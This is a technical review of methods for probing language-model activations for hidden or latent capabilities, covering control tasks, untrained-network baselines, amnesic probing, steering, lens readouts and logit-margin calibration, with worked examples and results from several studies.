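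Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks with a large MLP as the probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the control tags, but the codelengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. The difference between the two measures was clearest in the layer of word vectors below, which ignores context. The probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control tags there, a negative selectivity, because a control tag depends only on the word, while a real tag often depends on the sentence as well. The codelength was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. A second kind of code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, also gave shorter codelengths for the real tags. Voita and Titov report that codelength, unlike accuracy, is stable across ten probe settings.

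This method reveals when a probe's high score depends on a large supply of labels, but not when the probe learns a rule quickly. For example, a probe can quickly learn to label numbers "even" or "odd" from their last digit, so these labels have a short code on an untrained network too.

### The same probe on an untrained network

To check for such rules, a researcher can fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights and subtract that probe's score. As the cartoon scenes showed, she has to tune the penalty separately for each network, or the comparison will overstate the pretrained network's advantage. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on five tasks. For labelling named entities such as people, dates and organisations, their MLP scored 88.4% on pretrained GPT-2 and 35.9% on the random copy. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, it scored 87.1% on pretrained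 GPT-2 and 78.3% on the random copy, which is the same score as always giving the more common answer.

The result depends on how much of the network is random. On part of speech, the random copy of GPT-2 scored 46 points below the pretrained model. The untrained LSTM with trained word vectors scored 96.3%, only 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer.

A large gap between the pretrained and untrained networks also does not prove that the model learned the task. On the control tags, the MLP's accuracy was 24 points higher with pretrained GPT-2 than with the random copy, although the tags were arbitrary and GPT-2 could not have learned them. Pretraining had made the words easier to recognise, and the probe learned the tags itself. The same can happen with real tags, so the comparison with an untrained network needs another control.

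### What the input gives away

An input-only baseline is a probe trained on a simple description of the question instead of the model's activations. Suppose a probe on a larger model than the one in the first example gets 85% on 200 towns it was not trained on. A classifier that sees only the spelling of the names might get 72%, because Swedish names look different from Italian ones. If the probe picks up everything that spelling reveals, at most 13 of its 35 points above chance come from something other than spelling.

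The size of the gap depends on how the baseline describes each input. On Turkish part of speech, Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT vectors scored 0.13 bits below fastText but 0.52 bits above a baseline in which the probe learned a vector for each word from scratch. A baseline that identifies each town only by an arbitrary number doesn't help with unseen towns, because the probe has learned nothing about their numbers. The description has to use features that towns share, such as the letters or word pieces in their names.

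Subtraction can also hide what a model adds. Suppose the word alone settles the tag for 90 words out of 100, and the activations encode the tag only for the other 10. Ignoring lucky guesses, the baseline probe gets 90 right and the probe on the activations gets 10. Subtraction gives −80 points, although the activations contain exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the baseline to both probes:

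conditional score = Perf([B; Z]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Perf is the probe's performance on held-out data, B is the baseline description, Z is the activations, and the semicolon means the probe receives both vectors joined into one. The comparison probe gets zeros in place of the activations. In the example, the probe with activations gets 100 right and the comparison probe gets 90, so the score is +10. If Perf is the negative log loss, the score estimates how much usable information the activations add to the baseline.

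On ELMo, with the word vectors as B, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while the conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information the word vectors already supplied. For sentiment, the two methods gave nearly the same figures.

The score still depends on B and on the family of probes. Cues that B leaves out, or that the probe cannot extract from B, raise the model's score. If B is the full question and the probe can compute anything, the activations add nothing, so no model has any latent capability by this criterion.

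### Testing on new groups

The simplest protection against a probe memorising its training items is to test it on new ones, like the 200 held-out towns. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used such a test in a study of counting how many times a given letter occurs in a word. Small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models answered these questions with close to the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. But linear probes at the word's last token, tested on words absent from their training set, recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers.

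Datta and colleagues argue that a control task would be pointless in this design. They are right about memorised words, because a probe can only guess the arbitrary labels of new words, so selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. They also argue that a probe could not infer a letter count from token identities alone, but this is less convincing for whole words. "Nation" and "ration" may share the token "ation", and a linear probe could learn how many times a letter occurs in each common token and add up the counts. An input-only baseline on token identities would measure how well that works. Their other test is stronger because it uses single tokens, with no token in both the training and test sets. In the Qwen 2.5 3B model, the probes exceeded 90% on this test in the early layers.

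Test items may also be too similar to training items. A probe that has learned from Turin and Milan that Italian towns lie south of Paris will be right about Bergamo, even if the model encodes only the country. Researchers can hold out Italy and several other countries entirely. They can also hold out whole forms of expression for arithmetic, such as (a + b) × c, and whole topics for general knowledge. A low score on such a test is harder to interpret, because the probe may have relied on something specific to its training countries even though a direction that generalizes better existed.

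### Which controls a claim needs

| Control | False positive it catches | False positive it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe memorises words, items or positions that recur in the test | A rule that also works for new items |
| Restricted probe | The probe has room to memorise arbitrary labels | A simple rule that the probe learns itself |
| Description length | The probe needs very many labels | A rule that the probe learns from a few labels |
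| Untrained network | The architecture and the input are enough | Pretraining only made the input easier to read |
| Input-only baseline, with conditional probing | Surface features of the question give the answer away | Features that the baseline leaves out |
| Test on new items and groups | The probe remembers items, or the group they belong to | Cues that all groups share |

A claim of latent capability needs at least these three controls: a test on new items and groups, a comparison with an untrained network, and an input-only baseline with conditional probing. All three should use the same split and the same family of probes, with the penalty tuned separately for each on the training data. If items from training have to recur in the test, as common words do in running text, the claim also needs a control task. Measuring description length and restricting the probe make a result more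 convincing, but they cannot replace any of the three.

For the larger model in the towns example, 85% on new towns is not enough. The probe would also have to stay above the 75% threshold on towns in countries missing from its training set, and on those towns clearly beat probes trained on the untrained network's activations and on the spelling of the names.

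## When decodable and used come apart

A probe can pass all these controls and still decode information that the model does not use. Suppose the probe on the larger model stays accurate in new countries and clearly beats both comparisons, but the model still answers "Yes" to nearly every question. Then the latitude information in its activations does not determine its answers. If the criterion is taken as a claim about the model's own computation, it can therefore count unused information, and it can also miss information that the model uses.

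### Encoding what the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep information that doesn't help with their training task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which every main verb is in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three classes. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Then they trained probes to tell past from present tense, using different verbs for training and testing.

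The probes did about equally well on both sets of networks. On a network that adds up word vectors, they scored 82.2% when tense had never varied in training and 82.4% when it had, with chance at 50%. On an LSTM, the figures were 78.4% and 80.4%. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. In networks trained on all the pairs, starting from random vectors instead cut the probes' score on the adding network from 83.7% to 60.1%. With random starting vectors, the scores still stayed above chance, and varying tense in training still made almost no difference.

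In a simpler test, the networks had to determine whether two strings begin with the same letter, a or b. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random later position in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the c.

None of these networks was a transformer, and the argument is harder to make for a pretrained language model because nearly every property is useful to it. Tense, for example, helps to predict the next word in almost any text. The model may still not use a property on a particular prompt, but showing this requires an intervention.

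### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and check whether the model's predictions get worse. They train a linear probe for the property and then delete the direction it reads. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the step is

h ← h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

Afterwards, w·h is zero for every example, so that probe can no longer distinguish them. They train a new probe on what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe's accuracy is more than one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

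They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before they removed anything, it was right 94% of the time, largely because the word itself was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
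| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but deleting that information does not harm BERT's predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information (12 tags) lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but that result is weak because they removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many destroys nearly all of BERT's accuracy whichever directions are chosen. They also find that probe accuracy does not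 predict the effect of removal, but they tested only six properties, too few to say much about the correlation either way.

The phrase boundaries may go unused only at the last layer. When BERT has to fill in a masked word, as in pretraining, deleting phrase starts at the last layer lowers its score by 0.8 points and deleting phrase ends lowers it by 1.5, slightly more than random deletion does. Deletion lowers the score most at layers 5 to 7. So BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and then keep them through to the last layer, where a probe still finds them. Similarly, deleting part of speech in the masked setting did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers, so the layer where a probe does best can be a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

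Amnesic probing deletes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The model may therefore still use a property even if deleting it leaves the output unchanged. The deleted directions may also carry correlated properties, so a worse output does not prove that the model used the property being tested.

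Information that a model doesn't use to answer a question can still be evidence of latent capability, because a model that used it there would already be expressing the capability. The researcher can check whether the model uses latitude elsewhere. She could delete the north–south directions and ask questions such as whether Turin or Hamburg has colder winters. If the answers get much worse than they do after random deletion, later layers can probably read latitude, and the model just fails to apply it to her original question. If the deletion makes no difference on any prompt she tries, she has shown only that her probe can read latitude.

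### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) separates three claims that a probe might support. Let ζ be the value of some feature of the input x, and let φ(h) = w·h + b be a linear probe for ζ.

- The feature is weakly decodable if φ has a low error on held-out inputs from the distribution it was trained on.
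- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also has a low error after a change to the input that changes ζ.
- It is steerable if moving the activation along w changes the model's output in the way that a real change of input would.

For the last of these, suppose the changed input x′ has feature value ζ′. The edited activation is

h̃ = h + ((ζ′ − ζ) / ‖w‖²) w,

which raises the probe's reading by exactly ζ′ − ζ. The steerability risk is the average distance between the model's output given h̃ and its output when it really receives x′.

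In the towns example, changing "Paris" to "Rome" would test strong decodability. Turin lies south of Paris but north of Rome, so the right answer flips while the town stays the same. The output of a probe for the right answer should flip too. If it doesn't, the probe was detecting the town's location or country, and the model may never have compared the two cities.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the definitions to π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their feature was progress, measured as the share of the task's time remaining. A linear probe at layer 0 explained 95% of its variance. When they changed an instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple but kept the images the same, the probe's reading hardly changed, so it probably did not depend on the instruction. They retrained a probe at layer 10, with swapped instructions labelled as no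 progress. This probe responded to the swap but explained only 33% of the variance under the original instructions. They then shifted the layer 0 activation by 0.2 on the progress scale. Probes at later layers did not detect the shift, and the robot's planned movements came no closer to those from the later stage of the task.

They conclude that progress is strongly decodable but not steerable. The evidence for that combination is weak. The probe that responded to swapped instructions had been trained on swapped instructions, which the definition rules out. The steering test used the layer 0 probe, which had failed the test for strong decodability.

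A failed steering test is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the decoded information. As Mehrafarin and Konstas note, a linear classifier's weights partly serve to cancel noise, so they need not point along the difference between the classes. A researcher who steers along w can therefore miss the direction that the model uses. Successful steering doesn't establish that the model normally uses the information either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* cites earlier work which found that steering can work through a pathway that is normally dormant.

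### What representation requires

Neuroscientists make the same inference when they train classifiers on brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the name "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They argue that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information a classifier relies on. In the primary visual cortex, cells that respond to lines at a given angle form columns too fine for an ordinary scanner to resolve, yet classifiers can read the angle of a striped pattern from the scans. They may be relying on uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in how the cortex maps the visual field, or responses to the pattern's edges. Classifiers also decode motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from area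 MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

Part of this argument does not carry over to language models, because a probe on a transformer reads the exact vector that the next layer receives, whereas a scanner blurs the activity of many cells. But a probe can still rely on something that merely correlates with the property, or on a different code from the model's own. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* gives a simulated example in which a method based on the decimal features of numbers can decode a system that represents them in binary, because the two codes map systematically onto each other.

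Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. If they misrepresented Turin, they would stand for "north", and the model would answer "Yes" for that reason. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition and a related condition on use, but drops misrepresentation as a test, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

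A model that answers "Yes" for every town fails Harding's use condition on that question. Her conditions are relative to a task, however, so the same activations could represent latitude when the model answers a question about winters. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a weaker requirement, that the information be available to other parts of the system and able to influence them. This suits latent capability better, because the model need not already use the information it supposedly fails to express. The weaker requirement still excludes information that no later weights respond to, because that information is not available in any useful sense, even though every later layer of a transformer receives the activation vector.

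### Features that a linear probe misses

In the Othello case that Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes did poorly at classifying pieces as "black" or "white" because players alternate. A black piece is "mine" when the network is predicting a black move and "yours" when it is predicting a white one. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe cannot compute from the two. Ownership is the more useful thing to encode under the rules, because a legal move has to trap the opponent's pieces between the player's own. A researcher who tried only "black" or "white" might have concluded that the network does not represent the board.

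Some features are not represented along a single direction, whatever labels are used. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others in which the numbers in two-digit additions form a spiral. A linear regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 will do badly on a circle, since day 7 lies next to day 1, but a linear classifier with a separate output for each day can still distinguish all seven.

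### Steering where the logit lens finds nothing

Function vectors are a stranger case. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts that don't. Adding it to the activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compares this kind of steering with the logit lens, which reads tokens from an intermediate layer by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to that layer's activations. The comparison covers 12 tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering counts as successful if accuracy exceeds 10%, and the lens counts as successful if the right token is among its top ten more than 10% of the time.

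| Number of task–model pairs | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps was on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where adding a function vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens decoded it at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Function vectors passed through the output matrix yield mostly unrelated word fragments rather than answers, even on tasks where steering succeeds more than 90% of the time. The paper concludes that the vectors encode an instruction to carry out a computation.

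That interpretation is plausible, but the table overstates the conflict. The lens reads activations from unsteered prompts, where the model may not have started the computation that the function vector triggers. The scoring is also stricter for the lens, which has to identify the answer's first token as the next token, while for most tasks steering succeeds if the right answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens. Even after steering, the lens found the right token at most 7.8% of the time on the capitals task with Llama. At the last layer, the logit lens should give essentially the model's next-token scores. If that layer was among those tested, most of the correct answers must have started later in the reply or with a different token from the one scored.

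Some of the gap reflects information that the logit lens cannot decode. The lens scored 8% at naming a word's first letter on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. An MLP probe at layer 38 of 42 reached 91% on words missing from its training set, against 35% on a control task. MLP probes found the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked. Three of the other five involve the object-colour task, which failed the control in every model, so the test could not have shown whether the answer was decodable in those three cases.

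### Skills that need many tokens

Some answers are not yet in any activation when the question ends. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a long calculation may need more steps than that. When the model writes out intermediate results, each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's tests, Llama 3.1 8B got 9% of grade-school word problems right when it had to answer at once, and 85% when it reasoned in writing first. On multistep arithmetic, the figures were 0.4% and 66%. A probe on the last token of the question may correctly show that the answer is missing from that activation, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot do arithmetic.

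Researchers can instead look for the answer in the activations from the written reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied these activations into direct-answer runs. On average, 17% of them made Llama's answer correct, and 28% made Qwen's correct. For each question, the researchers then averaged the activations that had worked (c⁺) and, separately, those that had failed (c⁻). They rotated the last activation of the direct-answer prompt to point along c⁺ − 0.5c⁻. Over 25 tasks, this raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned in writing. Llama wrote an average of 19 tokens per question instead of 197.

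The rotation shows that the model can turn a suitable activation into a correct answer, sometimes through a few written steps, but it does not show that the model could have found that activation for itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the right answers to sort the activations into successes and failures. On a yes-no question, an activation that merely pushes the model towards the right word counts as a success, so the resulting direction can encode the answer itself. The results on a yes-no task about causal judgements are consistent with this. Qwen scored 56% directly and 55% with written reasoning, but 86% after the rotation. A single direction averaged over all the questions of each task left Llama's mean accuracy at 46%.

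### What other readouts are taught

Because a supervised probe may learn the task from its labels, researchers have proposed readouts that receive other kinds of supervision, or none.

The logit lens requires no additional training. It uses only the model's existing weights, so it cannot add knowledge, but it can find an answer only after the model has converted it into next-token scores. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, this rarely happened before the last third of the layers. The lens is therefore a good way to check a claim that the model contains an answer, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it is absent.

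The tuned lens adds a small correction at each layer before applying the output matrix. In the version that *Steerable but Not Decodable* uses, the correction rescales and shifts each dimension separately, and it is trained to match the model's own last-layer activation, not the right answers. It can still learn from the model's later layers, and a more flexible correction could learn a shortcut for what those layers compute. The readout might then show an answer at layer 10 that the model computes only at layer 20. A worse problem for latent capability is that when the model's final answer is wrong, the training target reflects that answer. Training then pulls the readout towards the model's output, when the researcher wants to know what the model can do beyond that output. The correction brought only one of 14 steerable cases over the threshold (this check counts a few more such cases than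 the table does).

Contrast-Consistent Search, the method of Burns and colleagues, uses no labels, so a high score on new questions cannot come from memorised answers. But its objective rewards any rule that confidently picks exactly one statement from each pair, whether or not that statement is true. One such rule is to pick the statement that most people would believe. With 4,096-dimensional activations and 800 pairs, Cover's counting theorem implies that a linear probe can satisfy the objective for any arbitrary set of picks, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the probe tracks truth. The objective is also unchanged if "true" and "false" are swapped, so somebody has to decide which of the probe's outputs means "true". Surface cues can satisfy the objective as well, so the method needs the same controls as a supervised probe.

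Decoders that answer questions in words are at the other extreme. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) takes activations from layer 15 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and feeds them into the first layer of a second copy of the model, which is fine-tuned with LoRA to answer questions about them, such as "What is the model's goal?" OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the 16,732 training items, each of which puts an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before an ordinary request. Pan and colleagues found that the decoder could recover the instruction's words directly from the activations at the instruction's token positions. They therefore sometimes hid those activations, so the decoder had to rely on what attention had carried over to the request.

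One of their tests largely prevents the decoder from supplying the answer itself. The model plays a famous person named in a hidden prompt, and the decoder sees only the activations from the user's messages, which are the same for every persona. The decoder's accuracy in naming the persona was 18.7 points higher than GPT-4's on a set of scientists and 2.7 points higher on an easier set, even though GPT-4 read the whole conversation. This is good evidence that the activations contain the persona, but the persona is a fact the prompt had just given the model, not a skill.

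Their other test is closer to latent capability but much harder to interpret. The decoder receives the activations for a phrase that mentions, say, LeBron James and has to name his sport. It beat linear probes by 32 points on average. But the decoder is itself a language model, so if the activations only identify James, it can supply "basketball" from its own weights, much as a calculator supplied the products for the random network. Researchers who use such decoders on models trained to forget something have the same problem. A fair comparison would give the decoder the name as plain text and measure how much the activations add.

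Here, though, the decoder began as a copy of the target, so its own knowledge is mostly the same as the target's. A correct answer may therefore be better evidence of what the model can express after a short LoRA run than of what the activations contain.

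## Where the answer is lost between activation and output

A correct answer that a probe can decode may be lost in the later layers, the final token scores, the choice of tokens or the grading of the text. Some of these losses are much easier to repair than others. To find where the answer is lost, researchers compare the probe's score with scores measured at later stages.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

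*Inside-Out* measures both ends of the path with the same formula. For a question q, take every pair of one correct answer a and one plausible incorrect answer ã. A scoring function S uses the model to rate answers. The model's knowledge relative to S is

K(S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs).

K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The full definition also averages over rephrasings of the question, but the experiments use one phrasing.

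An external scoring function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may use its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function. The study tries three external scores:

- P(a|q), the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
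- The same probability normalised for length.
- P(True), for which a new prompt shows the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of the option that means "correct".

The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question followed by the answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and tested it on about 1,700 others. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each test question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, graded them with a second language model, and added the reference answer if it was not among them.

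One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus (BMW makes an engine also called the B58). For Gemma 2 9B, the study shows two correct candidate answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. P(a|q) ranks three pairs correctly, its length-normalised version two, P(True) five and the probe all eight.

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of three models and four relations. Its lead over the best external score averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.57 would count as 14%. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though no correct answer had appeared in 1,000 samples and P(a|q) was below 0.01.

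Selecting from sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and choosing the one with the highest P(a|q) raised it to 22.3%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the accuracy of the probe's selection to 32.0%. The probe could therefore identify many correct answers that sampling had not produced.

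### Why the external score matters so much

P(True) was the best external score in every combination, and it is the reason for Llama's small gap. The probe's lead over the other two scores was considerably larger, so a researcher who had tried only those two would have concluded that Llama had much more hidden knowledge. Because the definition uses the best external score, adding more scores can shrink the gap but not widen it. Only three of the possible scores were tested, so 57% and 14% are upper limits on this probe's lead.

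P(a|q) is a poor measure of knowledge. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" split the available probability, and a longer name's probability is the product of more token probabilities, each below one. Gemma gives "Volvo Buses" a P(a|q) of nearly zero but a P(True) of 0.98.

Another doubt is that the probe could have learned to recognise the reference dataset's style of naming. Its correct training answers were ones whose wording matched the dataset, while its incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more common. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test also have the dataset's style. A classifier trained on the answer text alone would show how much this style contributes to the probe's performance.

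### A model that answers YES 1,200 times

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traces a yes-no judgement through to the final token scores. The main model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads premises and a candidate conclusion and has to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Of 1,200 conclusions, 600 are valid and 600 contain a single edit that makes them invalid, such as a negation. The model answers YES every time, so it scores 50%.

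The conclusions come from 30 logical structures. A linear probe trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, with each structure left out in turn, reaches an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. Word overlap between conclusion and premises gives an AUC of 0.759, so shared vocabulary alone does not explain the probe's performance.

Villuri and colleagues then look at the logit margin, the difference between the model's own scores for the two answers:

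m = z(YES) − z(NO) = (w(YES) − w(NO)) · h,

where z is a token's score, w its row in the output matrix and h the model's final vector. If the model has to choose between the two tokens, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. The margin requires no probe and no training, and its AUC is 0.887. In about 89% of pairs, the valid conclusion has a higher margin than the invalid one. But all 1,200 margins are positive, and their mean is 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the differences never change the answer.

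Answering YES only when m exceeds a threshold τ corrects much of the error. With τ fitted on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, accuracy rises from 50.0% to 81.0%. Fitting this one parameter closes 31 of the 39.8 percentage points between the model's accuracy and the probe's. Using the median margin as the threshold works equally well and requires no labels, only knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

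The same check would apply to the towns example. Suppose the margins for "Yes" over "No" are normally distributed, with a mean of 2.5 for northern towns, a mean of 1.5 for southern ones, and a standard deviation of 0.7 in each group. The model would then answer "Yes" about 99% of the time and be right 51% of the time, but counting only margins above 2 as "Yes" would raise its accuracy to 76%. A probe with 85% accuracy would be 34 points more accurate than the model's answers but only 9 points more accurate than the margin with this threshold.

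Worked examples in the prompt have much the same effect as the threshold. With four examples, the mean margin moves to 0.01 standard deviations from zero and accuracy rises to 81.9%, while the ranking of the conclusions stays similar (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model reason at length first gives 90.2% accuracy, more than any threshold on the original margins achieves, so the written reasoning probably adds computation.

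Larger models lose the answer in other places:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO. Its margins are nearly as accurate as the probe, so the answer is lost when the model writes its reply.

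Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the margins moved further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some of this correlation is built in, because a large enough offset forces accuracy to 50%. But the margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did, which supports their view that the wording mostly moves the threshold.

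Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one order of the options. The margin ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid items backwards, so changing the decision threshold cannot fix this.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are uninformative, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three regimes. They did not fine-tune any model to test them, so the last column here is an inference.

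| Regime | Margin | Probe | What the model lacks | Training likely to unlock the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | A suitable threshold | Very little, enough to shift one number |
| Concealed | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | A link from the decodable direction to the answer tokens | Enough labelled examples to find that direction |
| Absent | Low AUC | Low AUC | The judgement itself, as far as a linear probe can tell | Enough to teach the task, unless written reasoning suffices |

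If the answer is miscalibrated, training only has to teach the model that NO is right about half the time. A short run on examples with shuffled labels might be enough, since the median threshold needed no labels. If it worked, it would be unusually clear evidence that training had unlocked a capability the model already had, because shuffled labels contain no information about which conclusions are valid.

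A concealed answer is harder to recover, because the update has to find one direction in a space of a thousand or more dimensions and connect it to the answer tokens. A rank-1 LoRA correction has the right form for this, since it reads activations along one direction and writes along another. But it would have to learn the direction from labels, as the probe did, and would probably need a similar number of them. Success would be weaker evidence that the model already had the capability, because the labels might have taught it the task.

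Villuri and colleagues predict that nothing will help when the answer is absent from the model's activations. This prediction is too strong if it covers further training or written reasoning, which greatly raised accuracy on the word problems in Mehrafarin and Konstas's tests.

A model can also fall between regimes. The 0.6B model is mainly miscalibrated, but the probe's AUC is 0.076 higher than the margin's, a concealed part that Villuri and colleagues call small. Equivalently, the margin misorders about 11% of pairs and the probe under 4%, or about two thirds fewer. Some of that advantage may come from the probe's training labels.

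### A task with no clues in the answer

An edited conclusion can look wrong even to someone who has not read the premises. Villuri and colleagues measured this by removing the premises and retraining the probe. Its AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal was in the conclusions themselves. With negated conclusions, the probe still reached 0.933 without the premises. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The margin's 0.887 may also reflect both plausibility and logic.

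Their second task removes such clues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the candidate answer is a proposed final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so a probe that reads only the candidate performs at chance (AUC 0.500). Qwen3-0.6B again answers YES every time.

On paths of four to six steps, the margin reaches 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues classify as absent. The probe's low score is reassuring because it means the method does not produce a large gap on every task where a model fails.

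On paths of two or three steps, the margin scores 0.587, close to chance, and the probe scores 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than its lead on the logic task. So for this model, the task without clues in the answer looks more like concealment than miscalibration. This weakens the general claim that the answer is already in the output scores. The 1.7B model fits the claim better. Its margin scores 0.799, and a fitted threshold raises its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

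### What the answer text gives away

In many studies of hidden knowledge, the model writes an answer, somebody grades it, and a probe on the activations predicts the grade. Villuri and colleagues tried this by asking models to write the conclusions themselves. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness.

When answers were graded by keyword matching, the ten features reached an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two language models graded the answers more strictly, the features reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe 0.818. The tested models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so wrong answers were recognizable from the text itself.

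The grading method also mattered, since keyword matching marked 15.7% of the answers as correct and the strict judges only 5.5%. Keyword matches depend partly on surface features, so a probe can predict these grades without detecting correctness. Even before the model began its answer, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, outperformed every probe.

A probe that predicts grades therefore establishes hidden knowledge only if it predicts them better than the answer text and the question's difficulty do. But this evidence comes from one task, where failures are unusually visible. In *Inside-Out*, an incorrect name for someone's spouse looks much like the correct one, so an answer's length and completeness would probably be less useful for predicting whether it is right.

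### How much of the earlier evidence survives

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. On their own logic task this is right, but it does not follow for *Inside-Out*. That study computes P(True) from the scores of just two tokens, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect:

P(True) = σ(z(A) − z(B)).

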